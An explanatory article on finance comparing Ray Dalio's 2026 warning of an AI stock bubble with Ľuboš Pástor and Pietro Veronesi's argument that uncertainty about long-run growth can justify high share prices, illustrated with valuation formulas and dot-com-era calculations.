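# Ľuboš Pástor's rational-uncertainty account of AI share prices and Ray Dalio's October 2026 bubble warning

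## What Dalio and Pástor said in October 2026

American share indexes reached record highs in the first week of October 2026. Much of the gain had come from a few technology companies, which were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on artificial intelligence (AI) and borrowing a growing share of the money. Some investors and economists saw a bubble, a rise in prices above what expected future profits justify, while others thought the prices could be a reasonable bet on a technology whose effect on the economy nobody could yet measure.

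Ray Dalio, the American billionaire who founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, belongs to the first camp. Ľuboš Pástor, a Slovak-born finance professor at the University of Chicago, has worked out the second position in more detail than almost anyone, mostly in papers with his Chicago colleague Pietro Veronesi. Pástor has taught at Chicago since 1999. His university biography, Chicago Booth's *Lubos Pastor*, also lists a directorship at the fund company Vanguard and past service on the board of Slovakia's central bank. Dominik Stroukal, a Czech economist and opinion columnist for the business daily e15, contrasted the two men's views in mid-October.

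### The order of events

Pástor very probably spoke first. The Czech National Bank scheduled a conference in Prague for Tuesday 6 October to mark a hundred years since the founding of the National Bank of Czechoslovakia. Its programme, *New Challenges in Central Banking Conference*, lists Pástor as the keynote speaker from eleven until noon but gives no title for his talk. The panels covered surplus cash in the banking system, central bank independence and innovation.

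Dalio spoke on Wednesday 7 October at the Forbes Global CEO Conference in Singapore. Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, says he called AI a classic bubble that debt and rising interest rates could burst. He thought the market was near that point ("I think we are close to that") but gave no date. The report is time-stamped 12:20 in India, less than twenty-one hours after the keynote slot ended in Prague.

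Dalio had warned of a bubble before October 2026. In a headline of 21 November 2025 on Fortune's *bubble* page, he advises people not to sell just because there is a bubble, and to prepare for ten years of low returns. Fortune's *Bubbles* page carried a headline on 4 August 2026 describing the AI bubble as nearing the levels of 1929 and 2000, when two earlier American booms ended. In October, Dalio added the claim that the end was near.

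Stroukal's column appeared on Wednesday 14 October, a week after the Singapore remarks. Novinky's *Akcie spojené s AI se propadly* reports that shares in AI-related companies fell sharply that same week because investors had begun to doubt that the spending on chips and data centres would pay off. Analysts in the article called the fall a sobering-up after very fast growth and did not think the bubble had burst.

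The lecture that Stroukal describes is very likely the keynote of 6 October, but this is an inference. He writes only that Pástor had recently lectured in Prague at the central bank's invitation, which matches the keynote's host, city and timing. Stroukal gives no date for the lecture and the programme lists no subject for the keynote, so he could be describing a second talk from the same visit.

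If it holds, Pástor spoke before Dalio did in Singapore and cannot have been replying to those remarks. They would then be two separate statements that look like an exchange only because Stroukal paired them. Pástor may still have had in mind earlier warnings from Dalio or others, since the press had been discussing an AI bubble for a year. Stroukal introduces the lecture as a subtler view of the subject, not as an answer to Dalio.

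Pástor's work had been linked to AI shares about a year before Dalio's warning. In September 2025 the Foundation for Advancement of Research in Financial Economics (FARFE), an association of finance scholars and practitioners, awarded him and Veronesi its $75,000 Ross Prize for their 2009 paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. FARFE's *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* described steep rises followed by volatile declines during the internet boom of the 1990s, the biotech revolution of the 1980s and the electronics boom of the 1960s, and suggested that the pattern might be emerging again in AI shares. They gave their prize lecture on 18 October 2025, at a FARFE conference that also had one session on bubbles and another on AI. Ten days later the columnist Justin Fox applied their work to the AI boom at length in *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives,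 2025).

In September 2015, when share prices were falling around the world on fears about the Chinese economy, Pástor had already told the Czech daily Lidové noviny that "bubble" was too strong a word for the market. The phrase became the headline of Sochor (2015), in *Rozhovor s Ľubošom Pástorom*. He had also interviewed the bank's governor, Aleš Michl, before the Prague invitation, on stage in Chicago on 10 February 2026. The bank printed the conversation as Michl (2026), in *Governor's Talk at UChicago*.

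### Stroukal's column, claim by claim

Stroukal's piece is the main record of what Pástor said in Prague, so it matters who makes each claim in it. The column consists of the article under Stroukal's name, three summary points above it, and a one-line description that e15 wrote into the page for search engines and social networks. These parts differ in whom they credit. The column also has two headlines. The one on the page is a question about whether there is an AI bubble, followed by the answer that things are not so simple. The one for sharing, e15's *AI firmy jsou ziskové. Skutečné riziko se skrývá v dluhu*, translates as "AI firms are profitable. The real risk is hiding in debt".

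Stroukal's column opens by paraphrasing Dalio as saying that the valuations of large technology companies have become extreme, that the market expects unreasonably high profits from them, and that the inflow of capital resembles earlier speculative manias. This differs from the Singapore remarks reported by IANS, in which Dalio talked about borrowing, interest rates and the trouble owners have in turning paper wealth into cash. Stroukal does not date the warning he paraphrases, so he may be drawing on another of Dalio's many statements or condensing several. Someone who knew Dalio only from the column would think that he objects to high prices and overlooks debt, which was central to his remarks on 7 October.

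Stroukal then gives his own view. He thinks some fear is justified because investors have been through this before, and he grants that the amount invested in data centres and chips supports the sceptics. He puts it at more than $400 billion for 2026 alone, with unclear returns in many cases. But he thinks it is too simple to call the whole thing a classic bubble. He says this before mentioning Pástor and does not attribute it to him.

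Pástor's view follows, paraphrased in a single sentence: high share prices need not be irrational madness and can be a rational reaction to enormous uncertainty about how fast productivity (output per hour of work) will grow. This is a cautious statement about what is possible, and one can accept it and still think today's prices are too high. The caution is missing from the first summary point, in which Pástor "explains" high share prices by rational uncertainty. The phrase "rational uncertainty" is a handy name for his position, but it comes from the summary and not from any quotation of him.

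The second summary point contrasts today's market with the dot-com boom, the rise and collapse of internet shares between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. According to this point, profitable companies with large cash flows lead the market today, and the risk lies elsewhere. The third point is that the risk lies in debt, which companies increasingly use to pay for AI investment, and that losses could reach banks and credit funds if things go wrong. Neither point is attributed to Pástor.

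e15 attributes the debt warning to Pástor only in the page description, which invites readers to find out why he warns "mainly" of debt and hidden risks. That line is unsigned and meant to win clicks, and on newspaper sites an editor often writes such text instead of the author. Still, a warning about debt would be natural for a former central banker speaking to central bankers, and whoever wrote the description presumably had the column to hand. It is reasonable to guess that Pástor said something of the kind, but the evidence is much weaker than for the sentence about uncertainty. His published models don't help settle the question, because as FARFE and Fox describe them, they deal with uncertainty, learning and risk, and not with corporate borrowing.

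How far Pástor and Dalio disagree depends on whether the debt warning was Pástor's. If he did warn mainly of debt, he and Dalio agree about where the danger lies and differ on whether share prices are out of line with what investors could reasonably expect, which is a narrower disagreement than the column's framing implies. If the warning was Stroukal's or e15's, the only claim on record from Pástor's Prague lecture is about uncertainty and prices, and his position on AI debt is unknown.

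### Value, bubbles and risk

Answering that narrower question requires a standard for what a price ought to be. Economists use fundamental value, which is the value today of all the cash that a share is expected to pay its owner. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, because the owner has to wait for it and it may not come. The discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors require, measures how much less. At a rate of 10 per cent, a payment of $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

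Suppose a share will pay D one year from now, and that the payout then grows at a rate g every year without end. To an investor who requires a return of r, the first payout is worth D/(1 + r) today, the second D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², the third D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³, and so on. Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). So long as r is larger than g the terms shrink, and the endless series adds up to something simple:

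price = D / (r − g)

With a first payout of D = 1 a year from now, a discount rate of 10 per cent and annual growth of 6 per cent, that payout is worth 0.91 today, the second 0.88 and the third 0.84. All the payouts together are worth 1/0.04, or 25, of which the first ten contribute only about 7.7. More than two-thirds of the price therefore comes from payouts more than ten years away, which is why opinions about distant growth matter so much to the price of a growing company.

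Economists call this the Gordon growth model. According to Fox in Advisor Perspectives, it is a 1950s adaptation of a method that John Burr Williams published in 1938. The model breaks down when g reaches r, because it then divides by zero, and it gives negative prices when g is higher than r. No company can outgrow the discount rate forever, so more realistic models allow fast growth only for a time. Fast-growing technology companies also tend to pay no dividends, so Pástor and Veronesi start from book value, the accounting value of what the shareholders own, but the structure of the argument stays the same. Productivity, which Pástor mentions in the column, affects g because a technology that lets companies produce more from the same work can raise the profits from which they pay their owners.

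A bubble, as defined at the outset, is a price above fundamental value. If 6 per cent is the most growth anyone could reasonably expect from the share in the example, then a price of 40 is a bubble and a price of 25 is not. Whether a price is a bubble depends on what investors had reason to expect at the time, whatever happens later. If they reasonably expect 6 per cent and then learn that growth will be 2 per cent, the price drops from 25 to 12.5 and they lose half their money, even though there was no bubble. So neither a crash in AI shares nor continued gains would be enough to settle whether Dalio was right.

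Not everyone uses "bubble" this way. Pástor and Veronesi sometimes put the word in quotation marks and apply it to any steep rise followed by a fall. The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, leaves out fundamental value and defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity scatters around its average. By that rule, he finds that the American market has been in a bubble for a long time. An argument like Pástor's cannot refute this finding, because a good reason for a high price does not make the price any lower. It can only count against the claim that a price is unjustified. IANS quotes no definition from Dalio, but Stroukal attributes to him the complaint that expectations of profit are unreasonable, which is a claim about justification and so conflicts with Pástor's view.

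The value of r also depends on whether a share's risk is idiosyncratic or systematic. Idiosyncratic risk is confined to one firm or small sector, such as the risk that a chip design fails or a rival gets to market first. Investors can remove most of it by spreading their money. If the yearly return on each of a hundred shares has a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and the returns are unrelated, an equal holding of all hundred has a standard deviation of only 3 per cent. Systematic risk, such as the risk of a recession, affects the whole economy, so spreading money across shares does not reduce it. Investors demand a higher return for bearing it, so shares that carry more of it have a higher r and, for the same expected payouts, a lower price. In the paper that won the Ross Prize, a new technology starts with mostly idiosyncratic risk and takes on systematic risk as the economy adopts it.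 Pástor and Veronesi use this change to account for boom and bust without investor error.

The other large component of r is the return on safe government bonds. If that return rises and nothing else changes, every share is worth less, whether or not it was in a bubble. Dalio expects trouble to come from such a rise.

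## Dalio's case that debt and rising interest rates will burst the bubble

Dalio's October argument is more about what ends a bubble than what creates one. Tan (2026), in *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates*, gives the fullest report of it. Dalio told the Singapore panel that "all the supply", presumably of debt, was pushing interest rates up. He argued that the bubble starts to burst once those higher rates begin to hurt, and he thought the market was just short of that stage.

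Reports of the panel differ on who is borrowing. Tan describes investors taking on debt to keep buying into AI. According to the IANS report on Prokerala, the debt is funding AI investment itself, which mostly means companies building data centres. An investor who bought shares on credit may have to sell them when the lender wants the money back. When a company has borrowed to build a data centre, its difficulties affect the share price through lower profits, cancelled orders or an issue of new shares to raise cash. Most of Dalio's writing on bubbles concerns investors' debts, so it applies only partly to the AI companies' own.

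Some of the upward pressure on interest rates comes from government borrowing rather than AI. In a Bloomberg interview on 3 June, transcribed in *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio* (2026), Dalio began with the American government, which spends about $7 trillion a year and takes in about $5 trillion. It has to sell bonds to cover the gap, and if too few people want them, their yields rise. Rising rates could therefore lower AI share prices even if AI companies had borrowed nothing.

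### What higher rates do to share prices

The formula price = D/(r − g) shows how large the effect can be. The share with 6 per cent growth in the earlier example was worth 25 at a required return of 10 per cent. At 11 per cent it is worth 1/(0.11 − 0.06), or 20, a loss of 20 per cent. A share whose payouts grow by 2 per cent a year falls from 12.5 to 11.1, a loss of 11 per cent.

The faster-growing share loses more because more of its value lies far in the future. The same rise in r cuts the present value of a payout due next year by less than 1 per cent, but cuts that of a payout due in thirty years by about 24 per cent. If investors are buying AI shares mainly for distant profits, those shares should fall further than most when rates rise.

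If AI share prices fell only because interest rates rose, the prices before and after would each be correct for the rate at the time. Such a fall would support Dalio's claim that rising rates would trigger a drop, but not his claim that the shares were in a bubble.

In June he described the same pressure by comparing shares with bonds. If safe bonds yield 5 per cent and the share in the example returns 10 per cent, investors get 5 points as a reward for risk. If bond yields rise to 6 per cent and the share price stays at 25, the reward shrinks to 4 points. Investors who still want 5 points will pay only 20. Dalio argued that bond prices had fallen while share prices had risen, so the expected return on shares had become low compared with that on bonds.

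The market had not behaved this way by the autumn. Barotov (2026) reported in *Bublina dozrává, finanční podmínky se zpřísňují* that government bond yields were rising very sharply around the world at the end of September. Yet e15's *Starý strašák investorů ztratil sílu. AI přepsala pravidla akciového trhu*, a commentary on the same rise, found American shares still close to their records and asked whether the old rule had stopped working. The formula allows share prices to hold steady when interest rates rise. If expected growth goes from 6 to 7 per cent while r goes from 10 to 11, the price stays at 25. It can also stay there if investors accept a smaller reward for risk. The share price alone therefore can't distinguish good news about AI from the smaller reward for risk that worries Dalio.

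### Wealth and money

In Dalio's account, rising interest rates are the most common trigger for a bubble bursting, but his argument rests on a distinction between wealth and money. He explained it in an essay posted on X on 20 November 2025, which Wallstreetcn published in full translation as *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025). Financial wealth is the value of people's shares and other assets at current prices, while money is what they can spend. To turn wealth into money, owners have to sell their assets or live on the income from them.

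Dalio gives the example of a founder who sells $50 million of shares in a start-up at a price that values the whole company at $1 billion. There is now $1 billion of wealth on paper, though only $50 million has changed hands. The other $950 million is the sale price per share multiplied by the number of unsold shares. Prices on a stock exchange work the same way, since the latest trade sets the value of every share.

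Suppose the company has 100 million shares, and the founder sold 5 million of them at $10 each to the keenest buyers. Others might take 20 million shares at $7, and the remaining 75 million might find buyers only at $4. These sales would raise $50 million, $140 million and $300 million, or $490 million in all. The owners therefore couldn't all collect their share of the $1 billion valuation implied by the $10 price, although anyone who sold early and in small amounts could get $10 a share.

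Credit widens the gap. People who borrow to buy shares don't have to sell anything else, so prices can rise without a matching fall elsewhere, but the loans must be repaid in money. Dalio uses the American boom of 1927 to 1929 as his model. Buyers borrowed, prices rose, and the gains attracted more borrowers. Strong demand for credit and a central bank willing to let rates rise then made the debts more expensive. Borrowers sold shares to repay them, and prices fell. The shares that secured other loans lost value, so lenders cut back, which forced more sales.

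Anything that makes many owners need cash at once could set this off. In Singapore, Dalio mentioned wealth taxes. When he wrote the essay, California was considering a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires, under which someone with $1 billion in shares would have owed $50 million in cash. Wallstreetcn adds that the richest tenth of Americans held nearly 90 per cent of shares, so a tax on few people could lead to a lot of selling. New shares can also hurt prices, because they compete with existing shares for the same money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, reports that in August Dalio named rising rates and a surge in share issues as the two things that typically prick a bubble. SpaceX had gone public in June in the largest share offering ever, and OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to do the same.

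Dalio is right that shareholders could not all sell at today's prices, but this is true of every market at every price. Homeowners could not all sell at today's prices either, and that alone does not make houses too expensive. Each seller's cash also comes from a buyer, so a sale transfers money without destroying it. Forced sales that push a share below its fundamental value create a bargain for anyone who still has cash. The distinction does explain why prices can fall so far and so fast once many people have to sell.

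Dalio also uses the size of the gap to forecast returns. Business Today (2025) reports his finding that the value of American shares relative to money was the highest in at least 120 years. Based on the historical record, he expected returns over the following ten years to be close to zero or negative after inflation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 120 years contain only twelve separate ten-year periods.

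### Dalio's six signs

Dalio had built a gauge for spotting bubbles long before the AI boom. In Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, an article from early 2021, he defines a bubble as an unsustainably high price and measures it by six signs. Around the beginning of 2024, he applied the same six signs to AI-era shares in *Are We in a Stock Market Bubble?* and found that the market did not look "very bubbly". The readings below are percentiles, so 77 means that the gauge was higher than in about 77 per cent of the past record.

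| Sign | Early 2021 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are high by traditional measures of value | 82 | 73 |
| Prices assume conditions that cannot last | 77 | 67 |
| Many new buyers have come in | 95 | 55 |
| Optimism is widespread | 85 | neutral to slightly positive |
| Buyers use a lot of borrowed money | just under 80 | 23 |
| Buyers and companies commit far ahead | lowest of the six | 38 |
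| All six together | 77 | 52 |

The combined gauge stood at 100 in 1929 and 2000. Outsiders can't reproduce these numbers, because Dalio keeps the exact construction secret. The second sign is based on how fast earnings would have to grow for shares to beat bonds, and the last includes companies' spending on factories and equipment, which would reflect a data-centre boom. In 2024 that spending was low for American companies as a whole but at a record for the seven largest technology companies. Dalio judged those seven "a bit frothy". He was less confident in this verdict than in the one on the wider market, since nobody knew how much difference generative AI would make to their cash flows, an uncertainty close to the starting point of Pástor's account.

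His view had changed by late 2025. He reportedly said the market was 80 per cent of the way into a full-blown AI bubble (Asianet Newsable, *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We're 80% Into A Full-Blown 'AI Bubble'*), and in December he told CNBC that it was in a bubble "by almost all of those measures" (Marlow, 2025, *Billionaire Ray Dalio Issues Alert To Investors, Says 'Cracks Emerging'*). By June 2026 he put his bubble gauge close to its 1929 and 2000 levels, but not at them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble*). He has also called a bubble a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say when the market entered one. His labels are not always consistent. In January 2026, after the 80 per cent reading, he still described the AI boom as in the early stages of a bubble.

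Stroukal's paraphrase of Dalio in e15 cites extreme valuations and unreasonable hopes of profit, which match the first two signs in the table. It fairly describes part of Dalio's diagnosis but doesn't adequately explain why he expects a crash. In the November essay, Dalio says that people who test for a bubble by asking whether companies will eventually earn enough to justify their prices do not understand how bubbles work. It can take decades to find out whether they will, and in his view bubbles burst much sooner, when money stops flowing in and owners have to sell.

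If great uncertainty about growth can justify high prices, as Pástor argues, Dalio's first two signs are weaker evidence of a bubble. That uncertainty doesn't reduce the risks from borrowed money or a sudden need for cash. But even if Dalio is right about the forced selling to come, that wouldn't show that today's prices are higher than investors could reasonably pay.

### A good technology and a poor investment

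Pástor and Dalio don't have to disagree about the technology, either. In *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, Pringle (2026) reported in September on a World Economic Forum video in which Dalio called AI both one of the biggest forces for productivity and a bubble that would have "devastating effects on many people".

He sees no contradiction in this, because a share can cost too much even when the company does everything its owners hoped. For the share with a first payout of 1 and growth of 6 per cent, a buyer who pays 25 earns 10 per cent a year, 4 per cent from the payout and 6 per cent from growth. A buyer who pays 40 for the same share earns only 8.5 per cent.

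Dalio also explains why companies overspend on technologies that work. Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026) quotes him saying that "nobody can get it exactly right". A company that spends too little loses its share of the market, so each prefers to risk spending too much. Each decision may be sensible given what rivals are doing, but the industry can still end up with more data centres than it can pay for.

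### The record of his warnings

In 2021, Dalio did not think the whole market was in a bubble, but he put about 5 per cent of the thousand largest American companies in one, mostly young technology firms. Livewire Markets' *Which investment themes are hot (and not) as the bubble pops?* describes his next update, by which time the bubble in some of those shares had burst. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, then fell by roughly 25 per cent between January and October 2022. Dalio's gauge had correctly flagged some individual shares, but its middling reading for the market as a whole was little indication of a fall that size.

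Share prices have so far risen further after his AI warnings. Nvidia's shares fell on 20 November 2025, the day of the essay (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom is*). But the S&P 500 finished the year up 16 per cent (Bove, 2026, *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'*), and it was setting records again in the week Dalio spoke in Singapore.

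Dalio had told people not to sell, though, because tight monetary policy is what usually bursts a bubble, and Fortune (2025) quotes him in November saying "we're not going to have that now". The Standard's *AI boom is in early bubble phase Bridgewater founder Ray Dalio says* reports that in January he expected the next head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to favour lower rates, which would "inflate bubbles". By June long-term rates were rising even though, as he saw it, policymakers were trying to hold short-term rates down. His warnings became more urgent as the condition he had named came closer to being met, which is better than repeating the same alarm every few months.

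His defenders can also say that a warning about fragility is not a forecast of a date. In the 2021 article, Dalio himself called it "precarious" to time the top of a market with his gauge, and claimed only that it predicted fairly well which shares would do better than others over three to five years. That defence is reasonable for what he said up to the summer of 2026, but weaker for October, when he said that the bursting point was close. He didn't say how many months he meant, so no single quarter can prove him wrong, but the claim will have failed if rates keep climbing for another year or two and AI shares hold their value. His forecast of poor returns over ten years is more precise, but nobody can judge it before late 2035.

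## Pástor's case that uncertainty about growth raises share prices

Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that uncertainty about future cash flows, which made Dalio hesitate over AI in 2024, makes a share worth more. This follows from the formula price = D/(r − g), even though people usually pay less for things they understand poorly.

The share in the earlier example is worth 25 when investors require a 10 per cent return and are certain that its payout of 1 will grow by 6 per cent a year. If they instead think growth will be either 4 or 8 per cent, with equal chances, the share is worth 1/0.06, or 16.7, at 4 per cent and 1/0.02, or 50, at 8 per cent. The average is 33.3, a third more than before, although expected growth is still 6 per cent. If the two possibilities are 3 and 9 per cent, the values are 14.3 and 100, and the average is 57.1.

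Price is a convex function of growth, so the curve gets steeper as growth rises. Because growth compounds, two extra points of it add 25 to the price in the example, while two points fewer take away only 8.3. Pástor and Veronesi first built a full model on this effect in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003), and the 2002 working paper illustrates it with a company that has $1 million of book value. If book value grows by 10 per cent a year, it reaches $2.59 million after ten years. If it has equal chances of growing by 5 or 15 per cent a year, it reaches either $1.63 million or $4.05 million, an average of $2.84 million.

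The comparison holds next year's payout, expected growth and the required return fixed. The uncertainty also has to be about the long-run average growth rate, because the extra value comes from the chance that growth stays high for decades. If a new coin toss each year set growth at 4 or 8 per cent, expected payouts would grow by 6 per cent a year and the share would be worth 25 again.

For growth that is equally likely to be s points above or below its average g, the result is

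average price = D/(r − g) × 1/(1 − (s/(r − g))²)

The gap between r and g is 4 points here, so s = 2 multiplies the price by 1.33 and s = 3 by 2.29. As s approaches 4, growth in the better outcome approaches the discount rate and the price rises without limit. The formula stops being useful well before s reaches 4.

Pástor and Veronesi ran into this problem in one of their own examples. The finance economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson had argued that internet companies would need implausibly fast growth to justify their late-1990s prices. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) replied with the example of a share that has a discount rate of 20 per cent and sells for 50 times its next dividend. If growth is known, it must be 18 per cent to justify that price. If growth is equally likely to take any value in a range with a standard deviation of 4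 percentage points, an average of 13.06 per cent is enough. But that range extends to 19.99 per cent, just below the discount rate, and about three-fifths of the price comes from a 7 per cent chance that dividends grow by more than 19 per cent a year for ever. The example shows that uncertainty raises the price, but gives little indication of how much.

### An end date for unusual profits

The 2003 model avoids the problem by giving fast growth an end. A company can be worth more than its book value as long as it earns more on that book value than investors require. Eventually rivals copy the product or invent a better one, the unusual profits disappear, and the company is worth its book value. If this happens in T years, and the company pays no dividends until then, its value today is the book value expected at that date, discounted back to the present. With an unknown growth rate that follows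 a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the ratio of market value to book value is

market-to-book = exp[(m − r)T + σ²T²/2]

The last term is the effect of uncertainty. It is finite however large σ is, and it grows with the square of both the uncertainty and the time until competition arrives. (The 2002 working paper prints T instead of T² in this term, a slip that does not affect its full model.)

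In the full model, a company's profitability, its yearly profit divided by book value, drifts around an average that investors do not know. Pástor and Veronesi based the other inputs on typical American companies and assumed that competition would arrive after 15 years. A company that pays no dividends then has a market-to-book ratio of 1.41 if investors know its average profitability. The ratio rises to 1.72 if their estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and to 3.08 at 10 points. Dividends weaken the effect because money paid out early no longer compounds inside the company.

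### How learning lowers prices

Investors learn more about the average from each year of reported profits, so their uncertainty shrinks and the extra value shrinks with it. Suppose growth in the simple example is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9 per cent. The share would be worth 14.3, 25 or 100 at those rates, so its price is the average, 46.4. If investors then learn that growth will be 6 per cent, the price drops to 25. They lose 46 per cent even though growth matches the average they expected.

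Paying 46.4 was not a mistake, even though the price was most likely to fall. It falls in two of the three cases, but in the third it more than doubles, and that gain covers the losses in the other two. The likely fall was therefore not a reason to sell beforehand.

In the 2003 model, a new company that pays no dividends and has an initial uncertainty of 10 points starts with a market-to-book ratio of just over 3. The ratio falls to about 1.6 in five years, even though expected profitability does not change. American share data from 1963 to 2000 show the same pattern. The median ratio was 2.25 for newly listed companies and 1.25 for those ten years old. Among companies that paid no dividends, the median fell from 2.73 to 1.37.

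Young companies might have had higher prices only because they went on to earn more, so Pástor and Veronesi controlled for current profits and for up to 25 years of later profits and share returns. On their most cautious estimates, a one-year-old company was still worth about 5.5 per cent more than an otherwise identical two-year-old, and over 12 per cent more if neither paid dividends. Over-optimism could also explain the higher prices, since newly listed shares had negative returns in their first three years, before any adjustment for risk, as one would expect if buyers had been too hopeful. The age effect remains after controlling for later returns, so over-optimism probably does not explain all of it, but uncertainty and over-optimism may both contribute.

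### The Nasdaq peak of March 2000

The hardest case for the theory was the dot-com boom. The index of Nasdaq, the exchange where most young American technology companies listed their shares, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78 per cent, to 1,114, by October 2002. Pástor and Veronesi concluded in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* (2006) that the peak prices were "not necessarily" a bubble. The calculations that follow come from earlier versions of the paper, which they circulated in June and October 2004.

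They divided the combined market value of all Nasdaq companies on the day of the peak by the companies' book value at the end of 1999 and got a ratio of 8.55. These companies were earning about 10 per cent a year on their book value, while those on the two older New York exchanges, the NYSE and Amex, were earning 18.6 per cent. So investors must either have expected Nasdaq profits to improve a great deal or have been paying for the chance that they might.

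The model treats Nasdaq as one large company. Its long-run profitability equals that of the older exchanges plus an unknown extra amount. Each year there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that new competition arrives and brings market value down to book value, so unusual profits last 20 years on average. But competition might take a century to arrive, and a bell curve puts no upper limit on the extra profitability. Together these would make the price infinite again. Pástor and Veronesi therefore let the extra profitability fade by half every 50 years. They reached the same conclusions when they capped it instead.

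They then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which the model's price equalled the market price, and checked whether that amount also produced the observed volatility, the annualised standard deviation of returns. Uncertainty about long-run profitability raises volatility because each surprise in reported earnings changes what investors expect for many years ahead. Nasdaq's volatility was 41 per cent in March 2000 and averaged 47 per cent over the year. The results below assume that investors in shares wanted an extra return of 3 percentage points a year for bearing risk.

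| Expected extra profitability (points a year) | Uncertainty needed to match the price (points) | Volatility in the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | 86 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 59 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 47 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 28 |

With an extra 3 points of expected profitability, an uncertainty of 3.38 points matches both Nasdaq's price and its volatility. Without uncertainty, the same expectations give a market-to-book ratio of only 4.87 and a volatility of 25 per cent. On these numbers, uncertainty accounts for over two-fifths of Nasdaq's value at the peak.

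Whether investors could reasonably expect 3 extra points is debatable. Share analysts were forecasting long-term earnings growth of 28.8 per cent a year for the average Nasdaq company and 15.1 per cent for companies on the older exchanges, but a critic would call the analysts' enthusiasm part of the bubble. Past profits support this expectation less, since Nasdaq companies listed in 1972 earned 14.63 per cent on book value from 1973 to 1999, only 1.35 points more than companies listed elsewhere. The number of extra points investors had to expect also depends on how long unusual profits last. It is about 5 if competition arrives after 15 years on average, and about 2 if it takes 25 years. Some of Pástor and Veronesi's assumptions weakened their own case. For example, they assumed that competition brings market value all the way down to book value. If it falls only to 1.77 times book value,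 the historical average on the older exchanges, 1 extra point is enough.

The assumed reward for risk matters just as much. A smaller reward means a lower discount rate, so more of the price comes from the distant future, where uncertainty has the most effect. With 3 extra points of profitability but a reward of 5 points, the uncertainty needed to match the Nasdaq price would imply volatility of 76 per cent. Pástor and Veronesi defend their lower figure for the reward with estimates from around 2000, most of them between 1 and 5 points.

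Uncertainty about growth also makes share prices more sensitive to interest rates, so Pástor's account is more compatible with Dalio's warning about rates than it first appears. When the required return rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the share with a certain 6 per cent growth loses 20 per cent of its value. The share with equal chances of 4 and 8 per cent growth drops from 33.3 to 23.8, or 29 per cent. With equal chances of 3 and 9 per cent, it drops from 57.1 to 31.3, or 45 per cent. If uncertainty supports AI share prices, they are more exposed to rising rates than Dalio's reasoning requires, even if they are perfectly rational.

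Pástor and Veronesi attribute the Nasdaq crash to a fall in profitability, from 9 per cent in 1999 to minus 3 per cent in 2000. Investors who had been very unsure of the long-run average would have cut their estimate of it sharply, from 3 extra points to 0.9. In the model this lowers the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, and the actual ratio fell to 3.5. Lower uncertainty explains little of the crash. On one of their estimates, uncertainty was about 3 points at the end of both 1999 and 2000 and rose to about 4 by the end of 2001. Yet uncertainty cannot rise in their basic model, because investors in it only ever learn. They acknowledge the inconsistency and say that a more complicated version removes it.

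### Single companies

The same method gives mixed results for individual companies. Pástor and Veronesi assumed that a company's unusual profits would last 15 years on average, because one company can lose its lead sooner than a whole exchange. They kept the reward for risk at 3 percentage points.

| Company | Market-to-book ratio | Expected extra profitability (points) | Uncertainty needed (points) | Volatility in the model (%) | Observed volatility, March 2000 and whole year (%) |
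|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18.8 | 0 | 3.84 | 59 | 57 and 56 |
| Cisco | 39.0 | 4 | 3.33 | 60 | 50 and 69 |
| Yahoo | 78.4 | 4 | 4.40 | 82 | 75 and 91 |
| eBay | 27.9 | −2 | 5.83 | 116 | 129 and 114 |
| Amazon | 88.1 | 10 | 4.51 | 91 | 72 and 103 |

Investors didn't need to expect unusual profitability to justify Microsoft's price. eBay's shares were so volatile that its price could be justified even if investors expected it to do worse than companies on the older exchanges. Amazon's price was much harder to justify. It had just lost more than its book value in a year, and buyers had to expect it to beat those companies by about 10 points a year in the long run. Even with that expectation, the model's median forecast puts Amazon's book value after 15 years below its 1999 level. The average forecast is higher only because it includes a small chance of enormous success.

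Yahoo's price shows how much can depend on such a chance. If the model leaves out profitability more than three standard deviations from its expected value, Yahoo's market-to-book ratio falls from 78.4 to 56.4. The excluded outcomes with high profitability account for nearly all the difference, and their combined probability was about one in 700. Pástor and Veronesi reply that raising the uncertainty slightly, from 4.40 to 4.72 points, restores the price and still fits the observed volatility. That is true, but a good part of the price depended on whether the chance was one in 700 or one in 7,000, and no investor in 2000 could have had good evidence on that.

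### Uncertainty inferred from prices

Pástor and Veronesi choose whatever uncertainty makes the model agree with the market, so the agreement on price is no evidence for the theory. The volatility check is a real test because it can fail, and in most rows of the Nasdaq table it does. But changing moods would also make share prices volatile, so passing the test doesn't rule out a bubble. *The Behavior of Risk and Market Prices of Risk*, a study of options on Nasdaq shares, found that volatility rose along with the index between March 1999 and March 2001, although the two usually move in opposite directions. Growing uncertainty would produce that pattern, but growing speculation could too.

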